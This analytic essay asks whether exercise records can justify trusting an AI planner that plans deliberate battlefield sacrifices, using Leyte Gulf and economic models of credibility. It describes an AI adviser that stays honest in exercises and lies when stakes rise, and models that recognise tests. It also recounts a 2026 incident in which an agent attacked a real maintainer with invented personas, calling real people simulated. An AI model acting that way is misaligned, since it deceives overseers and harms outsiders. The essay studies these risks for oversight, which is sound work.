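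Small errors in estimating each link also compound. If exercises make every link look ten percentage points safer than it is in war, the plan's true chance of success is 24 per cent, not 40. If the exercise director always sends the enemy reserve to the river, the second and third links become certain, and the plan succeeds in 72 per cent of exercises instead of 40.

Each figure has to be the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held, because the links affect each other. At Leyte, the American air attacks on 24 October put Kurita about six hours behind schedule, which made it harder for him to exploit the decoy. They also made him turn west for a while, and although nobody had planned that turn as a deception, it helped persuade Halsey that he could safely leave. Recording only that the bait succeeded would attribute Halsey's decision entirely to Ozawa's carriers.

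The bridgehead plan's chance of success rises as each link holds. It is 45 per cent once the loss has stayed within its limit, and 80 per cent once the enemy reserve has committed itself. On day 4 the chance is probably somewhere between those two figures, depending on whether the reserve has committed itself or only started to move. The commander should ask the planner for its estimate of each remaining link, because a single figure for the whole plan would not show which link the planner rates least likely to hold.

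### Getting the enemy to notice

Ozawa wanted the Americans to find him, so he broke radio silence on 22 or 23 October, but for some reason they didn't hear him. He saw an American search plane on the morning of the 24th and assumed it had found his fleet, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Americans did not sight his carriers until late that afternoon.

A wargame can easily fail to test whether the enemy would find a weak garrison. If both sides look at the same map, the enemy player notices every weak garrison at once. Even when the game hides units, an umpire who wants to keep things moving may tell the enemy player about the opening. An exercise with real forces can do better, because the opposing side can send out its own drones and patrols and report only what they find. The result still depends on how closely its sensors and their operators resemble the enemy's.

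Ozawa also couldn't tell that Halsey had taken his bait. He turned north when he heard that Kurita had turned back, and turned south again only after hearing the fleet commander order Kurita to resume the attack. On the morning of the 25th he still thought the lure was failing, although Halsey had been steaming towards him all night.

A sharp fall in a planner's estimate does not always mean that the loss was unplanned. Ozawa's confidence fell although he had certainly meant to sacrifice his ships. He had received bad news about another force and could not see the enemy's decision. If an AI planner's estimate falls when the bridgehead is lost, the commander should check which reports reached the planner just beforehand.

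### What the enemy makes of it

Exercises give less evidence about how the enemy will interpret the sacrifice than about any other link. Nobody can measure this directly before a war, and the stand-in enemy in an exercise is based on somebody's guess about how a foreign commander will think.

Ozawa's one precedent was the battle for the Marianas in June 1944, when the American carriers stayed close to their invasion force and did not come out early to attack the Japanese fleet. A Japanese wargame based on that battle would have predicted that the decoy would fail. By October the Americans had much the same ships, but Halsey had replaced Raymond Spruance as commander. Halsey's orders let him go after major parts of the Japanese fleet if he had the chance. Osprey Publishing argues that, given those orders, his temperament and US Navy doctrine, he was almost bound to go north.

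So the true chance may have been far above Ozawa's 50-50. He said the Japanese always tried to adapt their plans to the American commander, but he could not remember who he had thought that commander was. Finding out might have improved his forecast more than many rehearsals against a generic American admiral.

Even a good model of Halsey might not have been enough, because several of his officers recognized the decoy. Arleigh Burke, chief of staff to Halsey's carrier commander, became convinced that Ozawa's force was bait. Two other admirals, Willis Lee and Gerald Bogan, were worried enough to query Halsey's staff. Halsey's intelligence officer wanted to wake him with a warning, but Halsey's own chief of staff objected that the admiral had already made up his mind and was finally asleep after 48 hours awake. If Halsey had slept earlier or had a different chief of staff, he might have heard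 the warning. A game in which one player or AI model represents the enemy leaves out such disagreement within a headquarters.

Halsey had tried bait himself about a week earlier. Japanese torpedoes had crippled two of his cruisers, the Canberra and the Houston, off Formosa. He had them towed slowly away, with a covering force that included two light carriers, and hoped that Japanese warships would come out to finish them off. Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima set out with two heavy cruisers, but turned back after deciding that Japanese pilots had wildly exaggerated American losses. Japanese aircraft did attack, and the Americans shot down most of a 107-plane strike, although one plane put another torpedo into the Houston.

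Halsey and Shima both received inflated reports from their own pilots, but only Halsey believed his. A stand-in enemy who always believes such reports, or never does, would have behaved like only one of the two commanders.

Halsey never meant the torpedoes to hit the cruisers, but he did mean to use the cruisers as bait afterwards. An AI planner might likewise lose a bridgehead unintentionally and then use the loss to draw out the reserve. It could truthfully say that it was using the loss, but not that it had planned it.

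Better models of enemy commanders might help. Niewood, the US Air Force official quoted earlier, suggested building AI "personas" of commanders and operators for wargames. But Losey points out that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe, so a persona of a Chinese general would have to rest largely on his writings, his career and Chinese exercises. It might imitate his doctrine well but still mispredict how he would respond to an undefended river crossing.

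### An enemy who has watched the exercises

A real enemy can also study the planner by watching its exercises, since large ones involve thousands of people and satellites can see the vehicles move. Suppose an AI planner gives up a forward position in exercise after exercise and then strikes from the flank. Its record improves each time, but a foreign intelligence officer who has noticed the pattern may look for a hidden brigade the next time a garrison seems too weak. If that halves the probability of the third link, from 0.7 to 0.35, the plan's overall chance of success falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The exercise record would not show this change, because the stand-in enemy had not studied the planner's earlier exercises.

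An enemy who recognises the bait could pretend to take it by sending a small force towards the river with the reserve's radio call signs while keeping the real reserve beside the road. The planner's sign of success would appear at noon on day 4, and the brigade would march into the force it was supposed to trap. The planner should therefore choose signs that are hard to fake. Tanks that a patrol has seen across the river are better evidence than radio traffic.

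Games played in software are easier to hide, but an enemy who stole a copy of the planner could still practice against it as often as he liked, much as researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Hashes of the advance predictions can be public, but an enemy could learn from the files themselves what the planner rates as good bait. The third party should therefore release the files only to reviewers with security clearance, even after the game.

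Secrecy makes the exercise record less complete. The army could keep its best kinds of bait out of large exercises, where foreigners are most likely to see them, but it would then go to war with sacrifices it had tested only in software. If it rehearsed them with real troops, it would learn more about its own side but might also teach the enemy to refuse them.

### The people who lose on purpose

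Soldiers in an exercise know they will go home afterwards. In the bridgehead, they would face a stronger enemy and have little prospect of help. Rowland's comparison of field trials with real battles suggests that the garrison might collapse much sooner than it did in rehearsal. If it fell on day 1, the enemy might take the crossing with the troops already there, without needing its reserve, while the northern brigade was still days away.

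A garrison fighting for its life may instead hold out longer than the plan allows, leaving the reserve no opening to exploit. The crew of the Houston kept firing by hand after the ship lost power, and the crew of the tug towing her refused to cast off. However, they were trying to save the ship and had not been ordered to sacrifice it.

Nishimura is the clearest case of a commander who knew he was the sacrifice. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he understood his mission and had good reports from his scout planes, though many accounts say he blundered into a trap. When he learned that Kurita was running late, he knew he had no hope of surviving, but he kept to his timetable. American destroyers and battleships sank both his battleships during the night. About ten men survived from each crew of 1,600.

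Shima, whose orders were so vague that he had chosen the destination himself, followed Nishimura into the same strait. He passed the burning ships, fired his torpedoes at gun flashes in the smoke, and turned back. It would have been hard to predict from any exercise that only Nishimura would press on. Nishimura's crews also served in a navy that was starting to use suicide pilots, so their obedience is a poor guide to how other troops would behave.

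Nishimura's obedience gained little, because Kurita was hours behind schedule and never used the opening. But if Nishimura had waited, he would have had to fight through the strait in daylight. When an AI planner directs a sacrifice, its plan should specify beforehand what the bait should do if the force meant to use the opening is late. An exercise can test whether that instruction reaches the right people, but not whether they will obey it once they know that obeying means dying.

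Whether the garrison knows the plan affects how it fights and whether the trap works. If the soldiers think they must hold at all costs, they may fight harder, and none of them can give the plan away if captured. But their officers will call for help, and a neighbouring commander who doesn't know the plan may send his tanks to save them, which would weaken the trap or warn the enemy that something is wrong. If the officers do know, they can slow the enemy and withdraw in time, but some may refuse their orders or pull out too early for the trap to work.

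An army can partly test in an exercise whether commanders will obey orders not to help a sacrificed sector. It could order a sector commander to hold with too few troops, give no reason, and count how often the neighbours send help against orders. They would probably disobey less often than in combat, where they would hear real casualties over the radio, so the exercise would make the plan look more reliable than it is.

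A sacrifice can also damage trust in later battles, which no single game would show. Survivors who found out that their own side had used them as bait would tell others, and the next garrison ordered to hold might wonder whether it was bait too, even if it wasn't. In a simulator, units usually start each game with no memory of the last one, so a planner could sacrifice a garrison in all 60 games without any loss of trust.

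### Orders that do not arrive

Exercises can test broken communications fairly well if the organisers accept the disruption. They could cut the radios without warning and leave the brigade commander to decide whether to march without knowing if the reserve has moved. Kurita was in that position. He had sent up two scout planes, but one reported seeing nothing and the other never reported. Two days earlier, an American submarine had sunk his first flagship, killing half of its communications staff.

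A plan can include a rule for what the brigade does if messages fail. The brigade might march at dawn on day 5 unless told otherwise, or stay put until told that the reserve has crossed the river. The first rule risks sending it into a reserve that never moved, and the second risks losing the garrison for nothing. The planner should have to choose a rule before the exercise starts, because either one will appear to work if an umpire lets the brigade commander know what happened across the river.

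The condition of the person deciding is harder to reproduce in an exercise, which can keep a staff awake for three days but can't safely sink their ship. Koyanagi said that the crews were visibly tired by the 25th, although their fighting spirit was high. They had been through two days of submarine and air attacks and had watched the Musashi burn.

### Leaders who see only the loss

Political leaders can also stop a sacrifice halfway. Leyte provides little evidence about this, because the Japanese high command urged Kurita on. But the American side offers an early example of distant leaders following a battle through partial reports. Halsey had sent out a plan to form a battleship force that could block the San Bernardino Strait. Admiral Nimitz in Hawaii and those in the White House map room received the message and wrongly assumed that the ships were on guard there.

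In the bridgehead example, a president might learn on the evening of day 3 that the enemy had killed or captured 400 soldiers. The expected benefit would not come until day 6. Officials cannot tell the soldiers' families or reporters that the loss was deliberate without telling the enemy. For three days the government would have to defend what looks like a blunder, and it might order a rescue that uses up the spare force. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the government lets the plan continue, the overall chance of success drops from 0.40 to 0.36.

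That 90 per cent is a guess, and wargames can do little to improve it. Organisers can ask former ministers to play the government, but the players know nobody has died. Before the plan begins, it would probably help more to brief the few leaders who could stop it and agree with them on the largest loss they would accept. The planner could then use that figure as its limit.

### What an army can measure in peacetime

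Other parts of a sacrifice, such as march times and fuel use, transfer much better from exercises to war. A road is the same length in wartime, and a tank uses about as much fuel per mile on a given route. An army can march a brigade along a similar road at night, with its supply trucks, and measure how long it takes, much as Moltke timed his garrison troops. Planners need to allow for breakdowns and delays in combat, but they know what kind of errors to expect and roughly how large they will be.

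Both sides at Leyte could rely on this sort of arithmetic. When Halsey learned that Kurita was through the strait, he reasoned correctly that his battleships were too far away to catch Kurita. Late that morning Kurita was still 50 or 60 miles from the gulf, two or three hours away at the speed he later used to go north. His ships could have reached it that afternoon if American attacks had not stopped them.

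For the bridgehead, the organisers could split the fourth link in two. Suppose the brigade has an 84 per cent chance of getting the order and leaving on time, and a 95 per cent chance of reaching the road by day 6 if it does. Together these give the 80 per cent in the table. Thirty timed marches would provide good evidence for the 95 per cent figure but almost none for the 84 per cent, which depends on whether the radios work under attack and whether a tired brigade commander with no news from the river gives the order to move.

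## Would the planner behave in war as it did in exercises?

An army can test a plan by timing its marches and jamming its own radios, but it may still know little about how the planner would behave in war. Software that reported losses honestly in 60 exercises might report them differently once real soldiers are dying. Economists have studied the human version of this problem since the 1980s, using models of advisers who earn trust on small matters and may abuse it on a large one.

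### An adviser who waits

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who has to rely on an adviser without knowing his motives. In each round the adviser learns something that she cannot see and reports on it. She acts on the report or ignores it, and later finds out whether it was true. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge him only by what he does, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy can also do this, and the theory describes when he gains more by building up his reputation and when he gains more by using it to deceive her.

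Here is a small case with invented figures. The commander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her adviser is a friend. They go through 60 exercises with a stake of 1 each, and then a war with a stake of 100. If she acts on a true report, an enemy loses the stake, because he has helped her. If she acts on a lie, he gains the stake, but she never listens to him again. An enemy who lies in the first exercise ends up with 1. One who tells the truth 60 times and then lies in the war ends up with

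$$-60+100=40$$

So the enemy waits, and because friends and enemies then have the same perfect record, the commander's estimate is still 80 per cent on the eve of war. If the war had been worth only 30, waiting would have left the enemy 30 points worse off overall. He would have lied in the first exercise instead, so the commander could have concluded from a single true report that she had a friend.

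On these figures, 200 exercises would also have exposed him, because he would have lost more by helping honestly in all of them than the war was worth to him. But that works only if honest help in an exercise hurts an enemy, and a correct forecast in a wargame kills nobody and captures nothing. If he lost 0.01 points per exercise instead of 1, he could help honestly in 5,000 of them, lose 50 points, and still gain overall.

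An AI planner could be an enemy in this sense if a foreign intelligence service had tampered with its training. It could also become one by accident, for example if a developer rewarded it for keeping commanders' confidence. In exercises, umpires soon reveal what happened, so accurate reports are the best way to keep that confidence. In a real battle, a reassuring lie on day 4 might work better if nobody could check the planner's account until day 6.

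### Raising the stakes by degrees

An army could narrow the gap by moving the planner from wargames to live exercises and then to small operations. If the same adviser has a stake of 1 today and *s* tomorrow, lying now gives him 1, while telling the truth now and lying tomorrow gives him *s* − 1. He gains by waiting only if *s* is more than 2, so an enemy gains nothing by waiting if the stakes never more than double from one round to the next. For example, rounds with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 could lead up to a war with a stake of 100.

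The first round in which people can die is the hard step, because it differs greatly from even the most elaborate exercise. The army could begin with a plan that gives up an empty outpost, where the planner's report matters but a lie would do limited damage.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, also find that stakes should start low and rise, but in a model with the roles reversed, where everyone knows what the adviser wants and the decision-maker may be hiding a bias. If the possible conflict between them is large, everyone does best when small decisions come first and bigger ones follow. The stakes should start lower and rise faster the larger the possible conflict is.

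Their reason for starting small should worry an army that hopes to expose a bad planner this way. Large future stakes give the biased party a motive to behave well for now, which keeps useful information flowing, and neither side wants the bias revealed at the start. A steep rise in stakes therefore encourages good behaviour without showing whether it will last. An army that promotes its planner quickly after every success would create such a rise.

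The difficulty of each exercise matters as well as its size. In Gryglewicz and Kolb's *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (2022), a firm that is either strong or weak decides in each period whether to keep up some costly good behaviour. Weak firms also keep it up when business is good, so the public learns nothing from it then. An oil company, for example, improves its reputation by keeping its green investments through a slump. After that, it can improve its reputation further only by keeping them through a worse one.

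By the same reasoning, the commander may learn less from 59 exercises in which the planner had nothing to lose by being honest than from one in which it had a lot to lose. The organisers could set up such an exercise by telling the planner that the army will withdraw it from use after one more unintended loss, then launching a surprise attack that takes a garrison it had meant to keep. If the planner still reports the loss as unintended, it has shown some candour, unless it recognised the episode as a test of honesty.

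### Keeping one's word when plans change

Plans go wrong for honest planners too. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a firm that sells to a long series of one-time customers. Before each sale, the firm privately learns its costs and which quality levels it can supply, then announces a quality and delivers the product. An honest firm always delivers the quality it announced, but an opportunistic firm may deliver a different one. Later customers know only whether the firm kept its word.

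In their example, a firm that supplies high quality to a trusting customer earns 1 when costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. Suppose costs are low 80 per cent of the time. A firm known for always supplying high quality may average only 0.6, because it has to deliver even when costs are high. A firm known for honesty can average close to 0.8, because when costs are high it announces low quality, earns nothing and keeps its reputation.

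An army should want a planner with a reputation for accurately reporting which losses it intended, even if the planner sometimes loses things by mistake. If a planner reports that it meant to lose the bridgehead but not the airfield, that admission should count in its favour. If the army drops planners for admitting mistakes, developers will supply ones that call every loss intended.

In the basic model, an honest firm never announces something it cannot do, but an honest planner sometimes will. It may promise on day 1 that the brigade will cut the road, then lose the only bridge to a flood. Fudenberg and colleagues show that their result also holds when the firm learns what it can do only after making its announcement. So a few broken promises need not ruin an honest planner's reputation, if the commander knows that events like floods can make a promise impossible to keep.

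However, the result protects the firm more than its customers, because an opportunistic firm can secure the same high payoff as an honest one by keeping its word for as long as that suits it. The result also requires the firm to be patient and have many sales ahead of it, whereas a planner may have nothing left to do after a war. Some planners may not remember their previous exercises or have any stake in future ones, so they would have no reputation to protect. Whether such a planner behaves the same way in war depends on its training and on any differences it can detect between war and exercises.

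### Signals and actions as a crisis grows

Payne's simulated nuclear crises give some evidence on whether a model's actions still match its words as the stakes rise. The models chose their signals and actions at the same time, so later events could not explain a mismatch. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always did what it signalled. As the crises became more dangerous, it tended to go further than it signalled, and a rival who had learned to trust it in the early turns would have been unprepared.

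The pattern looks a lot like Sobel's enemy, but the model was signalling to an opponent. Misleading an opponent is part of a general's job, and the bridgehead plan depends on it. Payne's games did not test whether a model would mislead its own side, and because they were games, they can't show what would change in a war. They suggest that an exercise record should report how well the planner's statements matched its orders separately for minor and desperate situations. An average over both could hide a drop in candour in the situations where the commander most needs it.

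### Can a model tell a test from real use?

A planner that behaves well only in exercises has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, most of them chats and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody needed the answer or was only scoring it, and used the share of answers that indicated a test as a score.

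Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen record of a test has a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each commercial developer's models, the newest did best. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest figure, and developers have released stronger models since.

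Suppose a planner is waiting for a real war to misbehave. With an AUROC of 0.88, it could recognise about 80 per cent of real operations while mistaking about 20 per cent of exercises for real ones. If it misbehaved whenever a situation looked real, its chance of getting through 60 independent exercises without misbehaving would be 0.8 to the power of 60, or less than one in half a million, so the army would almost certainly catch it. A more cautious planner could wait until it was nearly sure a situation was real, but it would then miss many real opportunities to misbehave.

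This is only mildly reassuring, because a headquarters offers better clues than a chat log does about whether a situation is real. Staffs label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, unclassified trials use stand-in data, and exercises have a scheduled end. A planner might need no skill to tell an exercise or trial from war. Test designers can remove some clues. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real use, but those scenarios did not have to imitate an invasion.

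Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked. Other researchers have tested whether recognising a test changes what models do, with mixed results. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same harmful requests with and without a note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on average. But they also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test, and another study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with harmful requests.

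A model's ability to recognise a test is also a poor guide to whether it will act on that recognition. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran eight experiments on up to 37 freely downloadable models. Changing how they framed a harmful request made a significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by about 5 points, but so did telling them that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 points in one case.

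An army therefore can't infer from a high AUROC that a planner will behave differently in war. It also can't infer much from a planner's not mentioning that it might be in an exercise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found signals inside six models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one. A planner's written reasoning might therefore not mention exercises even if its output depends on whether it is in one.

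### The July 2026 incident

Models might behave better in tests than in real use, but they can also treat real people as part of a test, as one did in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used it.

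In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish a hard task, which a mistake in the instructions had sometimes made harder.

While doing this, the model described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real outsider. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was real, and let the model continue with a simulated internet. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person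 and was out of bounds, but even after 16 it still attacked every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The model often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that he was an AI agent because his project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They think it came from training that favours finishing tasks, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

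Other models had similar problems, mostly to a lesser degree. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32 per cent. Six other models did so 8 per cent of the time or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

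The incident involved cybersecurity tasks, unusual permissions and few runs, so it is not a forecast of what a military planner would do. Anthropic later searched about 481 million of its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In those four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to real systems.

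The most troubling finding for the commander is that what Mythos 5 did during its task didn't match what it said when asked. On day 4 she will ask the planner whether it meant to lose the bridgehead and whether it understands that the garrison is real. Good answers would be weak evidence about how it reasons while writing orders. Reading that reasoning may not settle the matter either, because a bad argument that the targets are simulated can make a harmful action look innocent to a reviewer.

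### Treating a war as another exercise

A planner might therefore take a real war for one more game. This could happen even without motivated reasoning, because wars are so rare. Suppose a planner has been through 60 exercises and starts by assuming that one situation in 61 is a war. If it then sees reports that are ten times as likely in war as in an exercise, it should put the chance of war at

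$$\frac{1\times 10}{1\times 10+60\times 1}\approx 14\%$$

A planner that reasoned carefully would still conclude that it was probably in an exercise. It might then give up the garrison more readily than if it believed that 400 real lives were at stake.

This differs from the danger in Sobel's model because the planner need not change its behaviour. It could sacrifice troops freely in games and do the same in war. Its exercise record would then accurately predict its behaviour in war, but the army would have scored those sacrifices as successes because nobody died in the exercises.

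Making exercises more realistic helps against a planner that is waiting for a real war to start lying, because it becomes harder for the planner to tell when one has begun. But it also gives the planner more reason to think that a real war is an exercise. If organisers announce "this is not a drill" in every drill, the planner will learn to ignore the phrase. They could reserve an authenticated signal for real operations, but a planner waiting for a war could then infer from the signal's absence that it was in an exercise and should keep behaving well.

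An army should want a planner that behaves the same whether or not it thinks the war is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. An army could adopt the same rule. If a planner sacrifices a company in a wargame for a small gain and reasons that the troops are only counters, the army should record a failure, even if the planner's side won.

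### Change without a motive

The record can mislead even if the planner is not secretly an enemy and is not mistaken about whether it is in a game. A planner deceives the commander if it tells her something that its own estimates contradict, to make her believe it. But often a system's output changes only because its input has, as GPT-5.2's did in Payne's games when there was a deadline.

War would change a planner's input in many ways at once. Reports would be late, contradictory or missing, and the fighting could go on for weeks. AI agents on long tasks usually work from summaries of what they have already done, because they can't hold the full history. Suppose the planner decides on day 2 to defend the bridgehead after all, fails, and writes a summary on day 3 that says only "bridgehead given up under the original plan". On day 4 it tells the commander that the loss was intended. This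 is false, but the planner is not deceiving her, because it is relying on its own summary. A one-day exercise would not have produced this error. The model in the AISI investigation also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its task went on, although the evidence did not support that claim.

The planner's logged estimates, if it actually uses them, can help distinguish misreporting from error. If it tells the commander that a trap has an 80 per cent chance of working but its log records 25 per cent, it has contradicted itself, and she should ask why. If both figures are 80 per cent but such traps work only 40 per cent of the time, the planner's estimate is wrong.

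For the decision about her spare force, the cause makes no difference. In an earlier example, the commander's chance of success was at most 75.5 per cent however many exercises the planner had passed. That assumed the planner would behave as it had in them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it won't, for whatever reason, and that its sacrifices then work 30 per cent of the time. Her chance falls to

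$$0.9\times 0.755+0.1\times 0.3\approx 0.71$$

The cause does matter for what the army should do next. Longer exercises with damaged reports will probably expose ordinary errors, which the developer can then work on. But a planner that conceals its aims and recognises exercises will pass the longer ones too.

An army could look for signs of both in records it already has. After each exercise, it could ask a fresh copy of the planner to judge whether the record came from an exercise or a war, much as Li and colleagues did. The copy might judge 15 of 60 exercises to be real wars. If the planner had made false claims about its losses in four of those 15 and in only one of the other 45, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 85. The difference might come from deception or from the confusion of the more realistic exercises, but either would be a reason to discount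 the good results from the rest. If the copy judged none of the 60 to be real, the army would have no evidence about how the planner behaves when it thinks a war is real.

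## What reliance could an exercise record earn, and who would keep it?

Armies already trust people partly because of how they perform in exercises. In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion to one-star rank. Scott (2026), in *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth*, quotes him as wanting "proven competence, not paper credential". Davis (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*, reports that each service will pick its own format and that the options include digital wargames. If one wargame can help decide who becomes a general, 60 of them might justify believing an AI planner about one bridgehead.

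For an officer, though, the wargame is only one part of a long record. According to Task & Purpose, Anthony Tata, the Pentagon official in charge of personnel, wrote in a memo that the evaluation would complement the services' existing processes. Promotion boards also look at performance reports, assignments, education, awards and leadership experience (Gordon, 2026). By the time a colonel takes the wargame, superiors have watched him run real units for about twenty years, whereas an AI planner's record may consist only of games.

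It is also too early to know whether the evaluation picks good generals. Eastman (2026), in *Hegseth Puts Warfighting Skills at the Center of Military Promotions*, likens it to the Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941, large exercises that showcased the skills of Eisenhower and Patton. People remember those two because they went on to win. To learn how well the exercises picked commanders, someone would have to count the officers who did well in Louisiana and then failed in the war. The US Army might have gathered modern figures, since its 2020 scheme for assessing colonels included a Strategic Leader Exercise (*New Army Assessment Course Will Force Colonels to Think Like Generals*, 2020). But the Army has since cancelled its Command Assessment Program, according to Fox News.

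### What the commander knows about a colonel

If a colonel had proposed the bridgehead plan, the commander could guess how he felt about abandoning 400 soldiers, because she would feel much the same. He could lose his career or freedom for lying to her about it. She also has a fair idea of how people change under fire, from her own experience and a great deal of history, but nobody has comparable experience of AI planners.

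She could question both the colonel and an AI, and current models answer well. The US Army War College gave commercial AI models the oral examination it uses to test senior officers' strategic thinking, and no examiner failed any of them. Good answers are some guide to what a colonel will do, but they may be a poorer guide to what an AI will do, as the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks suggests.

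Defenders of the planner can fairly reply that human commanders also make excuses. Kurita and his chief of staff disagreed about why they had turned back at Leyte, and Ugaki restored his own side's sunken carriers. Human records are also rarely scored. Katherine Kuzminski, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that the legal requirement for officers to serve in jobs shared between the services can turn into "box checking". No promotion board seems to ask a colonel for a dated probability that his next sacrifice will succeed. A planner with 60 scored games would have better evidence of its forecasting ability than almost any living general has of his or hers.

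An army could settle part of this argument by asking officers to file the same forecasts in the same games. Suppose the officers gave their sacrifices an average 85 per cent chance of working and 60 per cent worked, while the AI planner gave its sacrifices an average 90 per cent chance and 78 per cent worked. The planner would be overconfident, but less so than the people who would otherwise draw up the plan. Comparing it with those officers is fairer than expecting perfect forecasts. But the comparison covers only games, and the commander has much better grounds for guessing how the officers will behave in war.

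A comparison of averages would also hide whether errors happen at the same time. If 20 officers each misread the enemy one week in 20, on average one of them is wrong each week, and his neighbours can help. If 20 headquarters use the same planner, it may be right everywhere for 19 weeks and wrong everywhere in the twentieth. An enemy who finds its weakness can exploit it along the whole front at once. An army that relies on a planner to plan sacrifices should therefore limit how many sacrifices are under way at the same time, however good the planner's record is.

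A long record also changes the people who rely on it. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had been tested for decades, and that its largely automatic mode had conditioned operators to trust its outputs. A review panel later found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question their sensor data.

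### Making a good record harder to earn

Game records often have a common weakness: the opponent had no reason to look for flaws. Paying opponents to beat the planner would address this, and the Ataraxos researchers paid theirs. An army could lend a few officers a copy of its planner for a month and pay them each time a sacrifice fails to bring the gain the planner predicted. It should pay them for preventing that gain rather than for winning the game, because they could win elsewhere on the map and leave the sacrifice untested.

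The opponents should also be free to tamper with what the planner reads. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to check models for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes. In the bridgehead example, an opponent might plant text in a captured document to persuade the planner that its trap is working. But even well-paid opponents are the army's own people, and they may all misjudge the foreign general in the same way. They also have a copy of the planner, which he may not have. If the planner beats them, that is good evidence that it has no easily found flaw, but weaker evidence that the general would take the bait.

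Testing in an unfamiliar simulator helps because the planner may have learned the quirks of the old one. The new simulator should come from a team with no ties to the developer, and the army should use it for only one round of tests, because the developer can train on whatever it learns from the results. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-assisted simulation. The project could supply more simulators, but if developers train planners on the same ones that testers use, the planners could learn those quirks too. A new simulator can also share an old mistake, as the Cold War games did when they left out the Soviet shortage of trucks.

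An army can learn how real enemies respond only by observing real enemies. It can do this without putting the planner in command, by having it forecast the course of operations that other people direct. The planner might forecast, for example, whether an enemy will move his reserve within two days of taking a village. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, writes that the same AI infrastructure can run on simulated data in peacetime and then switch to live data. If so, these forecasts would cost little, and the shared infrastructure would remove one clue that a planner could use to tell exercises from war.

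Even a short run of such forecasts would be valuable. Suppose the planner gives a 90 per cent chance that the enemy reserve will move in each of 20 separate cases, and it moves in 14. If the forecasts were right, there would be only about a one in 90 chance of the reserve moving 14 times or fewer. The army would have learned that this enemy is harder to bait than the simulated one, which it couldn't have learned from any number of games. The planner also couldn't have arranged these results.

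The drawback is that few real operations contain a planned sacrifice. Most of the villages would have fallen because the defenders were too weak, and an enemy may respond differently to a deliberate opening. Staffs may also never find out why the reserve moved.

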